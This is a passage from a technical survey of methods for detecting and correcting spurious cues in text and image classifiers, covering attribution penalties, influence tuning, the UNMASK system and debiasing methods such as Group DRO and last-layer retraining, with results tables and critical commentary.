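where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. Penalising these gradients discourages the network from responding to the marked inputs.

They tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. After ordinary training, the network scored 55% on the test images, but it scored 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares. The penalty removed this difference. In an experiment with coloured images, marking 50 examples, about 0.2% of the data, was enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training step included some of them.

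Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because ordinary validation data contains the same cue as the training data, so validation accuracy doesn't show which value works best. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two parts of the loss about equal in size.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied the idea to toxic comments on Wikipedia. Their convolutional classifier gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. They calculated each word's attribution $a_i$ with integrated gradients and added the penalty $\lambda \sum_i a_i^2$ for a list of identity terms. With the penalty, the probabilities were 14.1% and 14.4%.

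A simpler solution is to replace every identity term with the same special token, so the model can't tell the terms apart. The table compares the two methods on real comments and on artificial sentences that combine each identity term with the same toxic and harmless phrases. AUC is the chance that a toxic sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. The last row adds up how far each term's false positive rate is from the overall rate.

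| | Ordinary training | Terms replaced | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real comments | 95.5% | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| F1, real comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| AUC, artificial sentences | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Differences in false positives | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The penalty removed almost all of the unequal treatment without reducing accuracy on real comments. However, it increased training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes, or to 6 minutes with a rougher calculation of the attributions.

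Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did a similar experiment with BERT and posts from the social network Gab. They penalised 25 terms for groups of people, such as "muslim" and "black". To score a word $w$ in a text $x$, they measured how much the output $s$ changes when the word is hidden, and averaged this over many versions of the surrounding words:

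$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \text{ without } w)\big].$$

Because $\phi(w)$ is an average over contexts, a penalty on $\phi(w)^2$ still allows the model to use the word in a particular context. A hate speech classifier needs to do this, since "black" can appear in an insult or in an ordinary news report.

The researchers also ran the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the terms. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so accuracy here is the share of articles that a classifier did not flag.

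| Method | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Terms removed | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The strong penalty prevented about as many false alarms as removing the terms and harmed hate speech detection less. Results varied by several points between runs, so the weak penalty's apparent improvement in F1 could be due to chance. When trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, ordinary BERT already scored 92.3% on the news articles, and the strong penalty raised this to 95.4%.

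A low attribution score doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using a cue. The model may have switched to another word that appears alongside the listed ones, or the attribution method may be unfaithful, as Bastings and colleagues found for several methods. The artificial sentences and the news articles are therefore better evidence of success than the lower scores. Penalizing words also can't easily correct cues such as length or word overlap, which don't belong to any particular word.

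### Influence tuning

Han and Tsvetkov's influence tuning can handle such cues because it compares whole training examples. They demonstrated it on TextLen, where BERT must separate short texts from long ones and a token at the start, A or B, usually indicates the correct label.

Each correction starts with a probe, an example chosen at random from the training data. Suppose it is a long text that begins with B. The method then selects two small groups of other long texts, one whose members begin with B and one whose members begin with A. If the model judges only length, both groups should have the same influence on its prediction for the probe. The influence loss is the squared difference between their average influences:

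$$J = \left( \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(s_i, z) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(d_i, z) \right)^2.$$

Here $z$ is the probe, $s_i$ are the examples with the same token and $d_i$ are those with the other token. $I$ is gradient cosine, the similarity between the directions in which two examples push the model's parameters. For example, if the texts with B have influences of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 and those with A have 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, the averages are 0.55 and 0.40, so the loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$.

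Training alternates between ordinary fine-tuning and steps that reduce $J$. Since $J$ contains gradients, reducing it requires second derivatives of the ordinary loss, which take longer to compute. On TextLen, a round of influence tuning followed every 50 ordinary steps. Each round brought the difference between the groups close to zero, but the difference grew again during the next ordinary steps. By the end, it averaged 0.035, compared with 0.093 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.019 for a model trained on texts without the tokens.

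Han and Tsvetkov also tested a faster version called embedding tuning, which calculates influence from only a few parameters, the weights in the last layer for the correct label. Let $h$ be BERT's vector for a text and $p$ the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient of the loss for these weights is $(p-1)h$. Dividing it by its length removes the size of $p-1$, and the negative signs of the two gradients cancel, so the influence of one text on another becomes

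$$I = \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\|h_1\| \, \|h_2\|},$$

the cosine similarity of their vectors. Embedding tuning therefore makes BERT represent the probe as equally similar to texts with either token. This is a sensible goal, but someone could have arrived at it without any interpretation method.

### Results on TextLen and MSGS

TextLen has 1,500 training texts. The short ones average 15 words and the long ones 25, with a standard deviation of 4 for both. The tokens are the words "Negative." and "Positive.", which match the label in 90% of the training texts and 50% of the test texts. Because the two ranges of length overlap, even the best possible classifier using only length would be right about 89% of the time. The token provides additional information about the training labels, so a model trained only to do well on the training data can do better by using it.

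The second dataset comes from MSGS, the set of artificial grammar tasks by Warstadt and colleagues. In Han and Tsvetkov's example, the correct label depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the cue is whether the sentence begins with "the" or "a". The cue matches the label in 99.7% of the 5,000 training sentences and 66.7% of the test sentences.

They compared their methods with adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to recover the cue from BERT's vector while training BERT to make that classifier fail. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

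| Method | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% (p = 0.026) | 83.4% (p = 0.179) |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% (p = 0.003) | 88.2% (p = 0.015) |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% (p < 0.001) | 87.5% (p = 0.042) |
| Fine-tuning on data without the cue | 85.0% (p < 0.001) | |

Both methods improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Han and Tsvetkov state that influence tuning significantly outperformed adversarial training, but all the p-values in the table compare a method with ordinary fine-tuning. Influence tuning was ahead by 2.0 points on TextLen and 4.8 on MSGS. With only five runs each, these differences could be due to chance. Even adversarial training's 8-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning on MSGS was not significant, so its results must have varied a great deal between runs.

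Influence tuning works only if someone already knows the cue and has recorded which examples contain it. With this information for only 5% of the TextLen examples, the method's accuracy was 78.2%, about the same as that of adversarial training with this information for every example. On MSGS, accuracy was erratic, at 81.7% with 5% of the examples, 93.6% with half of them and 88.2% with all of them. These averages exclude runs in which the model failed to fit its training data.

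Influence tuning also needs exceptions, meaning training examples in which the cue doesn't accompany its usual label, because its second group consists of examples with the same label but a different cue. MSGS has only about 15 exceptions in its training data, so a random 5% sample would contain fewer than one on average. It is unclear what influence tuning could have compared in some of those runs. If a cue accompanied its label in every training example, the second group would always be empty.

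Both datasets are artificial. Han and Tsvetkov suggest using the method against gender and racial bias in real classifiers, but their experiments don't test this. They also used data in which the token no longer predicted the label to choose the training settings for TextLen, and someone who doesn't know the cue would have no such data.

### Searching for unknown cues

Ross and colleagues proposed a simple way to look for cues that nobody has identified yet. They train a model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train a second model with a penalty for relying on them. Repeating this produces several models that rely on different inputs, and an expert can choose the one that relies on the most sensible inputs. On the digits with grey squares, the second model no longer relied on the squares. On the 20 Newsgroups messages about religion, the models used different words in each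 round, but their test accuracy was unstable.

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) presents three filters for finding misleading words directly. The first ranks words by how much attention BERT gives them. The second compares the rankings on two datasets to flag words that matter in only one. Unlike "good", for example, "Spielberg" should matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews. This would also flag "delicious", which matters only for restaurants but is a good reason for a positive label, so the third filter replaces each remaining word with synonyms. If the model's accuracy changes a lot, the word is probably a shortcut. In one review of a kitchen product, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive.

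To check the results, crowd workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment. For film reviews, they considered 2% of the top 50 words spurious after the first filter, 4% after the second and 32% after the third. For kitchen products, the figures were 78%, 100% and 100%, mostly because the model relied on the names of utensils and brands. The full procedure identifies spurious words much better than attention alone, but two thirds of the words it listed for film reviews were ones the workers considered relevant.

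Wang and colleagues then hid the words that the workers had confirmed as spurious and retrained the models. Accuracy on reviews of a different kind of product rose by 1.4 points at most. In another experiment, BERT classified biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians, in data where gender was a strong cue. Hiding the identified words during training reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men also fell slightly.

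### UNMASK

UNMASK, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates finding cues, checking whether a model uses them and correcting the model. It starts with candidate patterns that a language model generates from unlabelled texts, each paired with a short program that detects it. For MultiNLI, the language model generated 625 candidates from 5,000 training pairs, and 172 remained after the system removed duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty programs.

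The next step tests whether each pattern correlates with a label, adjusts for the large number of tests, and repeats the test on separate data. It measures the strength of a correlation with the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid a) \,/\, \big(1 - P(y \mid a)\big)}{P(y \mid \text{not } a) \,/\, \big(1 - P(y \mid \text{not } a)\big)}.$$

If 83% of the pairs with pattern $a$ are contradictions, compared with a third of the other pairs, the odds ratio is $(0.83/0.17)/(0.33/0.67) \approx 10$. The researchers kept the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and reliability.

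UNMASK then tests in two ways whether the model uses each pattern. First, it checks whether the model gives the wrong label unusually often on training examples where the pattern points to that label. Second, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the edits. For the premise "A man naps on a bench", the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping" could become "Everyone is awake", which still contradicts the premise. If the model's average probability for the label clearly falls, the researchers count the pattern as one the model uses.

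This is a better test than deleting "nobody", which would change the right answer. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

BERT passed the test for nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa for six. The table shows five of the patterns, with the average change in the label's probability after the edit. These changes appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below three points for the patterns that only BERT used.

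| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
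| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The first three patterns match cues that researchers had found by other means, which is good evidence that the search works. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a model won't necessarily use a strong correlation. This is plausible, but the row is weak evidence for it, and it is safer to treat the pattern as unconfirmed. The change of 7.4 points is larger than the change for the pattern above it, which did pass for BERT. The last pattern also occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm an effect.

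They also ran the test on film reviews. The statistical step selected words such as "superb" and "stupid", but removing them while keeping the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. The researchers consider this the right outcome, because these words express the sentiment the task is meant to measure.

The results for CivilComments, the collection of toxic and harmless comments, are harder to accept as a list of spurious cues. Six of the ten patterns contain terms for religions, ethnicities or sexual orientations. Another consists of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing it reduced the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points, the largest change. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so the test shows that BERT depends on them without showing that this dependence is spurious. The figures for individual patterns are also too high, because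 the edits removed all the detected patterns from a comment at once.

The search can run without a model to test, in which case its results describe only the data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it this way on RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. They found cues in length, list items and headings, and apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in the safety questions.

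### Correction methods that need no interpretation

Once UNMASK has identified the cues, it corrects the model with methods that other researchers developed without using interpretations. Most of these methods require labels showing which examples contain a cue, and UNMASK's short programs can provide them in place of human annotators.

Group DRO, the method that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested in 2019, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group on which the model currently does worst:

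$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Doing well on the common groups can then no longer make up for failures on a rare one.

In last-layer retraining, researchers fine-tune the model in the usual way, then retrain only the final classification layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The retraining takes little compute, but it can work only if the model's internal vectors already contain the core feature in a form that the last layer can use.

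A product of experts starts with a small classifier that uses only the cues. During training, it multiplies this classifier's probabilities by those of the main model and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the input contains a negation, and the cue classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the main model still gives every label one third. The combined probability of contradiction is then 0.8. If that is the right label, the error is only 0.2, so the main model learns little from the example. If the right label is entailment, the error is 0.9 and the main model learns much more. After training, researchers discard the cue classifier and use only the main model.

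### Why no method wins on both tasks

A product of experts with extra weight for rare groups did best on HANS, the test of shortcuts based on shared words. It raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, and lowered its MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points. Tu and colleagues' version of BERT reached 62.5% on HANS after longer fine-tuning, so part of the 12.6-point gain might be available without identifying any cues.

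Last-layer retraining gave the best results on CivilComments. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%, while BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by people, so the automatic groups seem about as useful. The product of experts that had done best on HANS reached only 64.7% with BERT. On NLI, last-layer retraining did not improve results on HANS and lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points.

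Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this reversal to the kind of cue. In their view, a new final layer can't correct patterns of sentence structure that affect all three NLI labels, but reducing the weight of an identity term may be enough if BERT already represents the rest of the comment well. The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly. How the two models compare also depends on the task. RoBERTa relies less than BERT on word overlap, but before correction it did worse than BERT on the worst group in CivilComments.

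The best way to find the cues also depends on the correction method. To measure how much the language model's patterns contributed, the researchers replaced them with single words that correlate with toxicity. With last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% for the simple word list, 68.2% for the list after statistical filtering, and 71.8% for UNMASK's patterns. But with a product of experts, the simple word list reached 69.3% and UNMASK only 66.0%. For each of the eight identities, UNMASK's version wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones.

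One could also try to delete a cue from the model's internal vectors, as Bricken and colleagues did with a sparse autoencoder's feature for academic formatting. Ravuru and Srivastava tested a related method, LEACE, which erases the directions in the vectors that encode the confirmed cues. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 65.4%, but BERT lost about 15 points on MultiNLI. This severe loss is unsurprising, since a model that can't represent word overlap or negation will have trouble comparing two sentences.

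Reducing a model's reliance on one cue may increase its reliance on another. In *MiMu* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the class. The classifiers did worst on new pictures when the background was the only cue, and better when there was also a watermark, because they then relied less on the background. Removing the watermark could therefore make a model rely more on the background, which is the more harmful cue.

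Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this by not targeting any particular cue. They first train a model with a penalty on confident mistakes. They then train a second model to match the first one's outputs and attention weights, while hiding random parts of the second model's attention so that it has to use more of the input. They report better results on out-of-distribution tests of NLI, fact checking and image recognition. The method depends on attention being a reasonable guide to what the model uses.
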